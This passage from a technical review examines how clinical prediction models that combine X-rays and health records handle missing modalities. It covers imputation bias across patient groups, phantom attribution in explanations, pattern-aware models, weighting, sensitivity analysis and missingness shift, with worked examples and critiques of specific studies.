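MICE and Group MICE have almost the same overall AUROC, yet switching from one to the other halves the share of Black patients offered extra care. That drop is much too large to be chance variation among the test patients. The share of deaths missed is less certain because its standard error is about 8 percentage points for Black patients, which suggests that fewer than 40 Black patients in the test set died.

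Checking AUROC separately for each group would not have revealed the problem. Among Black patients, AUROC fell only from 0.781 with MICE to 0.765 with Group MICE, so the model ranked them against one another about equally well with either method. But their predicted risk as a group changed relative to everyone else's. Jeanselme and colleagues didn't report calibration by group, which would show more directly which groups' predicted risks were wrong.

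Black patients had results for 40.9 different tests on average, compared with 40.5 for other patients, so they did not have more missing tests either. However, they had fewer test orders in total, so some of their latest results may have been older.

No method was best for every group. Group MICE had the smallest gap between women and men, missing 37.1% of deaths among women and 36.7% among men. But it also had the largest gap by insurance, missing 34.1% of deaths among publicly insured patients and 45.8% among privately insured ones.

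This is good evidence that overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. It is weaker evidence about X-rays, because the missing data were single laboratory values and the model was rigid.

### Gaps that exist with complete data

Some differences between patient groups aren't caused by imputation. In CareBench, Yin and colleagues compared racial groups using only the 7,149 intensive-care stays with an X-ray, so no X-rays had to be imputed. Every model that combined X-rays with the structured record had a larger gap in AUPRC between the best-served and worst-served groups than the Transformer that used the record alone. The models DrFuse, SMIL, InfoReg and ShaSpec also tended to have larger gaps in calibration and in the rates of true and false alarms.

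AUPRC depends on how common a condition is, so it can differ between groups even if the model works equally well in both. Yin and colleagues also found larger gaps between groups in the share of true cases detected than in the rate of false alarms, and concluded that under-detection is the main problem. But a model that flags few patients has a false-alarm rate near zero in every group, so these rates can't differ much between groups.

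They didn't report the same comparison for the full cohort, where most patients lack an X-ray. Comparing the gaps in that cohort with those above would have given a first indication of whether missing X-rays widen the gaps.

Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, trained models on two emergency-department datasets derived from MIMIC. One model predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, and the other whether the patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. At prediction time, they hid each modality at random with a fixed probability, then measured, by race and by gender, the share of patients each model flagged and the share of true cases it found.

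Accuracy and both fairness measures declined even when Sampath and colleagues hid only 10% or 20% of the modalities. However, they seem to count a fall in these rates as a loss of fairness, even if the rates fall for every group. A model that finds fewer true cases in all groups alike has become less accurate, but the gap between groups has not grown. Hiding modalities at random also removes the main reason to expect unequal harm, since every group loses the same share of its data.

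The results with no data hidden are more informative. Using only vital signs, the model found 69.4% of the White patients who needed intensive care and 56.5% of the other patients who needed it. Using only chest X-rays, the admission model flagged nearly everyone, so it found practically all true cases in every group, but its AUROC was 0.513, barely better than guessing. Equal detection rates can therefore come from a model that is useless for every group.

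To separate the effect of filling in missing data from the effect of losing information, researchers could adapt the test proposed earlier for patients who all have X-rays. They would hide images at the rate each group actually lacks them and compare the gap between groups before and after.

### Telling the model the group or the pattern

In the example of groups A and B, adding group membership to the imputation model eliminated the error. Reducing such error is the usual reason for including auxiliary variables.

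A simulation by Jeanselme and colleagues supports the argument for cases where poor access is the problem. They simulated a majority group of 10,000 people and a minority group of 100. The disease changed one measurement in the majority and a different one in the minority, and the researchers hid the second measurement for half of the minority. MICE was fitted mostly to majority data, in which the second measurement stayed near zero even in sick people, so it tended to fill in healthy-looking values. Adding group membership to MICE raised the minority's AUROC from 0.629 to 0.733, while the overall AUROC stayed at 0.995.

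But in a second simulation, where data were missing because guidelines had been written around the majority's symptoms, the same change lowered the minority's AUROC from 0.795 to 0.758. In the MIMIC-III data, it was also associated with far more missed deaths among Black patients. One possible reason is that Group MICE used the group to fill in laboratory results, but the regression received those results without the group, so it may have treated group differences in the imputed values as differences in health.

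Missingness indicators performed better in these data. In MIMIC-III, adding them reduced the share of deaths missed in all six groups (Black and other patients, women and men, publicly and privately insured) with every imputation method tested. They did not undo the harm from Group MICE, which still missed 41.9% of deaths among Black patients. In the simulation of poor access, adding indicators to Group MICE lowered the minority group's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.661.

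A missingness indicator can mislead because data may be missing for different reasons in different groups. In group A, X-rays are usually missing because the doctor wasn't worried, while in group B they are often missing because the patient couldn't get one. A model with an indicator but no group membership would still predict 7.1% for both. The model needs both inputs, and enough patients from the smaller group to learn how they interact.

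Group membership is also a stand-in for the actual cause. If group B's clinic bought a machine for its night shift, a model that had learned the 8.2% risk would soon overstate the risk for patients there who had no X-ray. Recording the cause itself, such as which clinic the patient used, would make the change easier to detect. Jeanselme and colleagues still recommend that developers record group membership, so that they can compare the results of several imputation methods for each group.

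### Credit for tests that nobody did

Many medical models include an explanation that divides the predicted risk among the inputs. If the software fills in a missing test, the explanation can attribute part of the risk to that test. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measured it in 307 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The inputs were numerical summaries of brain scans and other tests, so the results may not apply to chest X-rays.

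All 307 people had complete data. Kamalov kept their cognitive test scores and demographics and hid every possible combination of four costly modalities: MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. This gave 15 missingness patterns for each person.

The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method starts from a reference prediction and adds the patient's modalities one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. A modality's Shapley value, $\varphi_k$, is its average effect over every order in which the modalities could be added. Phantom attribution is the share of the total that goes to absent modalities, ignoring plus and minus signs:

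$$\text{phantom attribution} = \frac{\sum_{k:\,R_k = 0} |\varphi_k|}{\sum_k |\varphi_k|}$$

Suppose that cognition raises a patient's risk by 12 points, age lowers it by 2, MRI raises it by 3, and a PET scan that the patient never had raises it by 3. Ignoring direction, these effects add up to 20 points, so the phantom share is 3 out of 20, or 15%.

Kamalov compared five strategies using the same kind of network each time. The table averages over all 15 patterns.

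| Strategy for absent modalities | AUROC | Phantom attribution, mean reference | Phantom attribution, background reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fill | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Mean fill with missingness indicator | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Learned placeholder | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Modality left out of the network | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

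The AUROCs are close together and not far below the 0.907 to 0.916 that the models reached with complete data. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that the explanation identifies the right inputs.

The Shapley value of zero under mean filling is an artefact of the mean reference. The calculation starts from a patient whose every input equals the training average. Mean filling sets the absent modality to that same average, so adding it does not change the model's output.

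The background reference instead averages the model's predictions over the values of real participants. Suppose that a logistic model predicts a 10% risk if the PET scan is negative and 50% if it is positive, and that half of the participants are positive. The average prediction is 30%. If a patient's missing scan is filled with the mean, the patient counts as "half positive" and the model predicts 25%. The explanation would then show a scan that was never done lowering the risk by 5 percentage points. The difference comes from the curvature of the logistic function, which also biases predictions after mean filling.

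With the background reference, phantom attribution rose from 5–10% with one modality absent to 28–45% with all four absent. Patients with poor access to tests would therefore tend to get the least reliable explanations, although Kamalov didn't compare demographic groups. When only one modality was absent, PET received the most phantom attribution under every strategy and the genetic test the least.

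Kamalov had expected little phantom credit when the network used a placeholder or left the modality out. These networks learned from complete records with modalities hidden at random, so absence carried no information about the outcome, which counts against the suggestion that informative absence explains the result. Part of the credit may belong to the observed data. If poor memory scores often go with a positive PET scan, a good model will adjust its prediction for that when the scan is missing. The background reference draws scans from all participants, whatever their memory scores, so this adjustment appears as credit for the scan. The same effect could help explain why multiple imputation, which estimates the scan from those scores, had the highest phantom attribution.

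### What language models wrote about the absent tests

Some systems pass these figures to a language model, which writes a short report for the doctor. Kamalov had three open-weight Qwen2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 write 51,200 reports about 40 of the participants. Each version of the task gave the models more guidance, and in the last one, software checked their claims and returned the wrong ones for up to three rounds of revision.

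| Guidance given to the language model | Absent tests acknowledged: Qwen | Absent tests acknowledged: Sonnet | Correct about a missing test's value: Qwen | Correct about a missing test's value: Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and a list of observed tests | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| The same, plus the names of absent tests | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| A template with a field for absent tests | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
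| The template and software checks | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the absent tests also cut the share of the Qwen models' claims that cited a missing test as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.09%. But overall, it led the models to report a missing test in 3% of the reports where nothing was missing. This never happened with the template, which let them enter "none". In one report, a model treated four missing tests as reassuring negative results, much as filling gaps with zeros can record a missing X-ray as showing no opacity.

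Phantom attribution in the prediction model made such mistakes more likely, though the effect was small. Kamalov reports that the odds of citing an absent test doubled for each unit of phantom attribution, where one unit is the full range from 0% to 100%. An increase from 11.7% (the best strategy) to 22.6% (the worst) would raise the odds by only about 8%. Each additional absent test multiplied the odds by 2.4.

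The last two columns of the table cover statements about whether doing a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov checked these by restoring the hidden result and seeing whether the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. The risk moved that much for about 26% of the Qwen models' statements and 17% of Sonnet's. Always writing that the test would make no difference would have been right about 74% and 83% of the time, respectively, which is better than every result in those columns except Sonnet's 99.9%.

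Kamalov also had the Qwen models write reports on 60 participants whose tests were actually missing. The models acknowledged absent tests and cited them as evidence about as often as when tests were deliberately masked. Kamalov couldn't check the models' statements about the value of a missing test, because there was no result to restore.

A hospital would face the same obstacle, because the software that raised Sonnet's accuracy to 99.9% relied on results the hospital wouldn't have. The hospital could instead report how much the predicted risk varies over a range of plausible results, as PRIMO can, but a range learned from patients who had the test would again depend on the missing-at-random assumption.

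## Methods that use or correct for the missingness pattern

Some methods use the absence of an X-ray, which the hospital can always observe, as evidence about the patient's risk. These methods can work even when the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Others treat the absence as a source of bias to correct, which requires an assumption about why the X-ray is missing.

### Missingness indicators and separate models

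In the opacity example, where doctors X-rayed 300 of 1,000 patients because of an unrecorded suspicion, a straight-line model retrained on mean-filled data gave the wrong risk to every group. Adding a missingness indicator fixes it. With R = 1 if the patient has an X-ray and R = 0 if not, the fitted model is

$$\hat p = 0.05 + 0.25x - 0.143(1 - R)$$

The last term is zero for X-rayed patients, whose predicted risks are 30% with an opacity and 5% without. Patients without an X-ray have x = 0.6 from the mean fill, so their predicted risk is 5% + 15% − 14.3% = 5.7%, which is correct. The fill value no longer affects the prediction. If the team had filled the gaps with 0, the indicator's coefficient would have been +0.7 points, again giving 5.7%.

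Giving the model a single coefficient for a missing X-ray works although the data are MNAR, but it assumes that the absence changes the risk by the same amount for everyone. A missing X-ray is reassuring in a patient with a sprained wrist, but in a patient in shock it may mean that the patient was too unstable to move. A single coefficient averages these effects. To separate them, the model needs terms that let the effect of absence depend on the rest of the record, or it can be a flexible model, such as a decision tree, that learns this dependence from the data. Even the single coefficient can help a good deal, as it did in the intensive-care data of Jeanselme and colleagues.

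Mercaldo and Blume propose fitting a separate model to each missingness pattern, which lets every coefficient differ between patterns. Each model uses only the modalities its patients have, so nothing needs to be imputed. But each model is also fitted to fewer patients. In the MIMIC-IV cohort of Liang and colleagues, one pattern includes only eight readmissions, too few to fit a separate model. A compromise is to fit all the patterns together and keep the coefficients for rare patterns close to those for common ones unless there is clear evidence that they differ.

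### Transformers that skip absent inputs

A transformer is a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers, called a token, and then updates each token with a weighted average of the others. The weights, known as attention, depend on how well the tokens match. Masked attention removes absent inputs from this average. With q and k for the numbers the network compares, d for their length and m for a mask that is 1 for a present token and 0 for an absent one, the weights are

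$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log m\right)$$

A present token keeps its weight because the logarithm of 1 is 0, while an absent token gets a weight of exactly zero because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

*Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness* (Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda, 2026) applies this to chest X-rays and clinical data. The dataset pairs 62,071 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with ten clinical features, such as vital signs and the patient's main complaint, and the task is to identify 14 findings, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Training also uses modality dropout, which hides one of the two modalities for a random 30% of patients who have both, so that the network learns to handle missing modalities.

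In one experiment, they trained every model on complete records and then removed one modality from every test patient's record. The AUROCs below are averages over the 14 findings, weighted by how common each finding is.

| Method | Both modalities | X-ray only | Clinical data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked attention | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Zeros in the same network | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Largest value across available modalities | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
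| Separate models | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Caruso and colleagues say that their model consistently outperforms the alternatives. It is the only one that does well in every column of the results, but taking the largest value was slightly better without clinical data, and a separate clinical model was just as good without X-rays. Filling in missing data with zeros did badly mainly because a network trained on complete records could not learn that zeros meant "absent". When 75% of the training patients lacked an X-ray, the same network with zeros scored 0.79 on complete test records, against 0.81 for masked attention, and the difference was within the variation between runs. No ablation removes only modality dropout, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from masking and how much from training with modalities missing.

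All these gaps were random, and Caruso and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't represent the process that causes missing data. In the opacity example, suppose a team trains a masked transformer on only the 300 X-rayed patients and hides some of their X-rays at random. The patients whose X-rays are hidden die at the average rate for the 300, so the network learns a risk of 20% for patients without an X-ray. Mean filling gives the same result, but the true risk for the 700 patients who were never X-rayed is 5.7%. If the team instead trains on all 1,000 patients and hides 15% of the real X-rays, the group without a visible X-ray includes the 700 and 45 sicker patients, and the network learns a risk of 6.6%. Skipping a missing input avoids inventing its content, but the risk the model assigns to patients without an X-ray still depends on whose X-rays were absent in training.

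### Pattern embedding, reconstruction and the rectifier

CRL-MMNAR, the full model of Liang and colleagues, learns from natural missingness and uses the pattern at several points. First, a small network turns the missingness pattern R into a list of numbers, z, called a pattern embedding. A second network has to work out from z which of the eight possible patterns the patient has, which keeps z from losing that information. The model then uses z to adjust each modality's representation, $e_m$:

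$$e_m^{\text{gated}} = R_m\, \sigma(W_m z + b_m) \odot e_m$$

The function σ returns numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gate can therefore, for example, scale down parts of a radiology report's representation when there is no discharge summary and leave them unchanged when there is one. $R_m$ is 0 for an absent modality, which removes it, and masked attention combines the remaining modalities.

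The second component is reconstruction. During training, the model hides a modality that the patient has, recomputes the patient's overall representation from the rest, and tries to predict the hidden modality's representation. The penalty depends on the angle between the predicted and real representation vectors, and is zero when they point the same way. Liang and colleagues use reconstruction only during training. They don't insert the result for patients who lack the modality, so a biased estimate can't enter those patients' data directly.

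The last component, the rectifier, corrects the finished predictions. It takes held-out patients with pattern r and averages the difference between outcome and predicted risk:

$$\hat\tau_r = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i:\,R_i = r}(y_i - \hat p_i)$$

The rectifier $\hat\tau_r$ is the calibration error for pattern $r$ with its sign reversed. If its absolute value exceeds a chosen threshold, the model adds it to the predicted risk of every new patient with that pattern. In Liang and colleagues' example, patients with only a structured record have an average residual of +8 points, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 38%. For the 700 patients without X-rays in the opacity example, the rectifier is 5.7% − 20%, or −14.3 points, which completely removes the error from mean filling. Calculating the rectifier requires the patients' outcomes but no assumption about the missing X-rays.

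The correction fixes only the average. Suppose that half of the 700 patients had a predicted risk of 10% and half had 30%. Subtracting 14.3 points gives −4.3% and 15.7%. The model has to raise the negative figure to about zero, which makes the average 7.9% instead of 5.7%. Adding the correction on a log-odds scale would keep every risk between 0% and 100%.

Small groups are a bigger problem. Liang and colleagues estimate the rectifier from 2,400 patients, of whom about eight would lack only the discharge summary. One more readmission among those eight changes the correction by 12 percentage points. The threshold doesn't prevent this because it blocks only small corrections, and small groups tend to produce large ones by chance.

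The ablation adds the components one after another. The figures are AUROCs.

| Model | MIMIC-IV: readmission | MIMIC-IV: intensive care | MIMIC-IV: death within 90 days | eICU: readmission | eICU: death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.706 | 0.788 | 0.870 | 0.759 | 0.901 |
| + pattern-aware fusion | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.904 | 0.787 | 0.923 |
| + reconstruction | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.933 | 0.804 | 0.935 |
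| + rectifier and recalibration | 0.773 | 0.868 | 0.957 | 0.819 | 0.946 |

Pattern-aware fusion gives the largest or joint-largest gain for every outcome. In MIMIC-IV, the full model outperformed the best of 13 competing models by 0.032 for readmission, 0.023 for intensive care and 0.007 for death.

The last row's gain of 0.024 for death is puzzling. The rectifier adds the same number to the predicted risk of every patient with the same missingness pattern, and recalibration with a logistic curve keeps patients in order. Except where risks hit the limits, neither step can change how the model ranks patients who share a pattern. The whole gain would have to come from reordering patients with different patterns, although the fusion network had already used the pattern. If the earlier rows used only one network, the final model's averaging over three may explain part of the gain.

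### Is a missingness pattern a treatment?

Liang and colleagues call the pattern a "treatment variable" and describe the rectifier as an estimate of its effect on the outcome. The idea is reasonable because an X-ray can change a patient's care and so their chance of survival, but the average residual doesn't measure that effect.

In the opacity example, the rectifier is −14.3 points even though X-rays have no effect on survival. It reflects only that doctors X-rayed the sicker patients and that the imputation was wrong. Someone who read it as a treatment effect would wrongly conclude that not X-raying a patient cuts the risk of death by 14.3 points.

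In the paper's causal diagram, an unobserved health state influences the contents of the modalities, the missingness pattern and the outcome. To separate the effect of the pattern from the influence of the health state, the patient's representation would have to capture everything that affects both the pattern and the outcome. If it did, the pattern would add no information about doctors' unrecorded suspicions, which motivated the method. The pattern is also poorly defined as a "treatment", because a missing X-ray can mean that the doctor decided against one or that the patient came in 2018, after the X-ray collection ended. Liang and colleagues concede that their "proxy assumptions may not fully capture underlying causal mechanisms". These problems don't make the predictions worse, because a correction for risk only has to match the outcomes of similar patients in future.

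### Adjusting for an unobserved cause

Zhu and colleagues have a different aim. They want predictions that don't rely on whatever caused the data to be missing, so that a model works beyond the hospital that trained it. Suppose an unobserved factor Z, such as severity or access to care, affects both the pattern and the outcome. An ordinary model implicitly averages over what the patient's data reveal about Z:

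$$P(Y \mid X_{obs}, R) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X_{obs}, z)\, P(z \mid X_{obs}, R)$$

Backdoor adjustment, a technique from causal inference, replaces the weights with ones that don't depend on the patient's observed data. In simplified form, the version that Zhu and colleagues use is

$$P(Y \mid R, do(X_{obs})) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X_{obs}, z)\, P(z \mid R)$$

The notation $do(X_{obs})$ means that someone sets the data from outside, as in an experiment, so the data carry no evidence about Z.

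The formula requires values of Z, which nobody has recorded, so Zhu and colleagues construct a substitute. They take patients with every modality, hide one modality at random, and pass the remaining modalities through a trained network, which outputs a list of 128 numbers for each patient. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into 64 groups for MIMIC-IV, and each group's average becomes an entry in a "confounder dictionary". For a new patient, the model computes a weighted average of the entries and adds it to the patient's representation.

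A second component splits each representation into a "causal" part and a "biased" part. One copy of the network learns patterns that predict the outcome easily, and the other learns what remains. The method then swaps the biased parts between patients, which trains the classifier to ignore them.

Zhu and colleagues added both components, the dictionary and the split, to MUSE, a network that links patients to their available modalities in a graph. In MIMIC-IV, AUROC rose from 0.900 to 0.928 for death and from 0.715 to 0.749 for readmission. Most of the gain came from the split. For readmission, the dictionary alone brought AUROC to 0.727 and the split alone to 0.744. The researchers attribute the dictionary's small contribution to the low rate of missing data. The dictionary's contents mattered somewhat, since replacing its entries with random ones lowered AUROC to 0.744, the same as with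 the split alone.

The evidence for the causal interpretation is much weaker than the evidence for accuracy. The dictionary is built from patients with complete data, whose modalities are hidden at random, so it can't capture a doctor's reason for not ordering a test. The weights also depend partly on the patient's own representation, which the formula was meant to rule out. Nor does training identify which features cause disease. In a dataset on atrial fibrillation, age dropped out of the ten most influential inputs. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success, although age is a well-established risk factor for the condition.

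The tests don't measure the promised benefit either, because the training and test patients came from the same datasets, where data were missing for the same reasons. If the missingness pattern predicts the outcome, a model that ignores it should do slightly worse on such a test. The gains therefore suggest that the extra network components helped in some other way.

### Weighting the complete patients

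Inverse probability weighting also tries to remove the effect of selection, but it does so with an explicit assumption. The method keeps only patients with complete data and gives more weight to those who resemble the patients it leaves out. With C for the recorded variables that determine absence, each complete patient's weight is

$$w(C) = \frac{1}{P(R = (1, \ldots, 1) \mid C)}$$

In the earlier oxygen example, doctors X-rayed 80% of patients with low oxygen and 10% of those with normal oxygen, so the weights are 1.25 and 10. The 200 X-rayed patients with low oxygen count as 250, and the 75 with normal oxygen count as 750. The weighted number of opacities is 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 10, or 200, which is correct. But large weights make the results unstable. The five X-rayed patients with normal oxygen and an opacity count as 50, so one more or one fewer such patient would change the total by ten.

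Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, apply the weights in both training and evaluation. They aim to estimate how useful a modality would be if every patient had it, rather than to improve predictions for patients with missing modalities. This estimate matters to a hospital deciding whether to do more X-rays.

In the simulation described earlier, the outcome was "yes" if either of two inputs was "yes". Two other simulations used different outcomes. All three hid data by the same rule, which usually made a case incomplete if its first input was "yes".

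| Outcome is "yes" when | First input's AUROC: all / complete / weighted | Second input's AUROC: all / complete / weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Either input is (OR) | 0.83 / 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| Both inputs are (AND) | 0.84 / 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Exactly one input is (XOR) | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.80 / 0.49 |

The OR and AND results in the published table are swapped relative to the stated rule. Calculating from that rule in the complete cases gives 0.67 and 0.92 for OR, and 0.94 and 0.78 for AND, so either the labels or the direction of the rule must be reversed in the paper.

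In the XOR row, neither input predicts the outcome on its own, but the second appears quite informative in the complete cases. This is because the first input is "no" in 80% of those cases, and whenever it is "no", the outcome equals the second input. Weighting restores the balance of the first input, and the second no longer appears informative.

Choi and colleagues then studied 98,397 adults at Columbia University Medical Center who had an electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound within a year of each other. The task was to detect structural heart disease, which 20.56% of them had. Only 12,587 (12.79%) had a chest X-ray. After weighting, the AUROC was 0.82 for the electrocardiogram, 0.73 for the X-ray and 0.83 for both. The paper's text says the combined model did slightly worse than the electrocardiogram alone, which doesn't match these figures, but a difference of 0.01 is within the variation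 between batches.

The researchers also divided the information about the disease into parts unique to each test, shared by both, and available only from the two combined. The part unique to X-rays fell from about 5% of the total to 1.8% after weighting, and they conclude that X-rays are not independently useful for this diagnosis. But the unique part was 0.01 bits both before and after, and its percentage fell because the estimate of shared information rose from 0.10 to 0.48 bits. The new total of 0.57 bits is also doubtful. A disease with a prevalence of 20.56% involves only 0.73 bits of uncertainty, so the two tests would have to remove more than three quarters of it, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.83. The conclusion may still be right, because adding the X-ray barely changed the AUROC, but the information estimates support it only weakly.

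Weighting still assumes MAR, and it assumes that every type of patient has some chance of complete data. In the opacity example, nothing in the record predicts who gets an X-ray, so each of the 300 patients with an X-ray has the same weight, 3.33. The weighted number of opacities is 600, but the true number is 200. Choi and colleagues found the same failure when they made the XOR data MNAR. An input with no predictive value had an AUROC of 0.80 in the complete cases, and its AUROC was still 0.80 after weighting. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they describe MNAR as an open question for the method.

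### How different would the missing X-rays have to be?

If MAR is doubtful and no method can replace it with something certain, a team can at least find out how wrong it would have to be to change a decision. This is called sensitivity analysis. There are two standard ways to set it up, which split the joint distribution of the data and the pattern differently:

$$p(x, r) = p(x)\,P(r \mid x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(x, r) = P(r)\,p(x \mid r)$$

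A selection model describes how the chance that a patient gets an X-ray depends on what the X-ray would show. A pattern-mixture model describes how patients without an X-ray differ from those with one. Each model contains a quantity that the recorded data can't determine, so the analyst tries a range of values for it.

In the opacity example, let q be the share of the 700 patients without an X-ray who have an opacity. Their average risk of death is

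$$\text{risk} = 5\% + 25\% \times q$$

The table shows the risk for several values of q. The last column expresses each q in selection-model terms, as the share of all opacities that the doctors would have X-rayed, given that they found 180.

| q | Risk without an X-ray | Share of opacities X-rayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (the truth) | 5.7% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 56% |
| 40% | 15% | 39% |
| 60% (MAR) | 20% | 30% |

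Suppose a ward reviews every patient with a predicted risk above 15%. Under MAR it would review all 700 patients, but if q is below 40% it would review none. A q above 40% implies that the doctors failed to X-ray more than 61% of the patients with an opacity. A radiologist probably has an opinion on whether that is plausible, even if they have none on whether the data are MAR.

If the hospital knows which of the 700 patients died, it can predict risk without q, because 40 deaths among 700 patients is a 5.7% risk. Sensitivity analysis is more useful when those outcomes are missing too, when a team could train only on X-rayed patients, or when the question is whether a patient has an opacity. Even when the deaths are known, q remains uncertain. If patients whose opacities are never X-rayed have a 50% risk of death instead of 30%, the same 40 deaths imply a q of 1.6%.

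The approach is harder to apply to latent representations, because few people could say how much one dimension of an X-ray embedding might differ between patients with and without an X-ray. It makes more sense to vary a finding that doctors recognise and see how the predicted risk changes.

### When the reasons for absence change

The main weakness of pattern-aware models is missingness shift. When the scanner fails for everyone, as in the earlier example, the pattern-aware model still predicts 5.7%, although the true risk without an X-ray is now 10%. A model trained on all 1,000 patients using only the structured record predicts 10% whether or not the scanner fails.

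| Situation | True risk without an X-ray | Pattern-aware model | Record-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose as before | 5.7% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Scanner down for everyone | 10% | 5.7% | 10% |

Most failures are partial. If the hospital loses a random 10% of its usual X-rays, the true risk among patients without an X-ray rises only to 6.3%. The pattern-aware model is then off by 0.6 points and the record-only model by 3.7. In this example, the pattern-aware model remains more accurate until the hospital randomly loses about 41% of its X-rays, but its error is more dangerous because it understates the risk.

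Differences in hospital practice, as well as equipment, can shift the missingness pattern. A new hospital may X-ray everyone on admission or have different rules for writing summaries. Choi and colleagues point out that research can also cause a shift, because evidence that a modality is useful encourages hospitals to collect more of it. So can the way researchers prepare the data. Liang and colleagues counted a discharge summary as present if staff wrote it up to 24 hours after the patient left. A hospital that ran the model at the moment of discharge would have many patients whose summaries were merely late, and the model would treat them like patients who never had one. Liang and colleagues mention shifts between health systems as a risk but leave testing them to future work.

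A hospital can re-estimate the rectifier after a shift, but only once new outcomes are known, which takes 30 days for readmission and 90 days for the other outcomes. It can get an earlier warning by tracking the share of patients with each missingness pattern. If the share with an X-ray drops from 30% to 15% in a week, for example, the hospital can investigate before any outcomes are known.

### Choosing a method and reporting it

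A model that uses the missingness pattern is the better choice if it will run where the team trained it, the reasons for missing data are stable, and each common pattern has enough patients with known outcomes. A hospital that trains on its own records and checks calibration for each pattern every few months meets these conditions.

A model that doesn't use the missingness pattern is safer if it will be used at hospitals that order the test differently, or if the hospital plans to change who gets the test. It is also safer when data are missing partly because of how researchers built the dataset, as in MIMIC-IV, because no working hospital will have the same gaps. Deleting the missingness indicator isn't enough, because a flexible model can recognise a constant fill value. Training a record-only model on all patients is a simple way to make sure the pattern isn't used.

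A hospital can also keep both models and record why each X-ray is missing. It can then use the pattern-aware model when the doctor decided against an X-ray and the record-only model when the scanner was down.

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should state how much data was missing, how they handled it, and why they left any data out. They should also explain how users should deal with poor or unavailable inputs once the model is in use. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies, consider whether the analysis handled missing data appropriately. A statement such as "we replaced missing X-ray features with zeros" covers only how the missing data was handled. Beyond these items, readers of a multimodal study would need the number of patients, outcome rate and calibration for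 each missingness pattern, along with whatever the team knows about why the modalities were absent.
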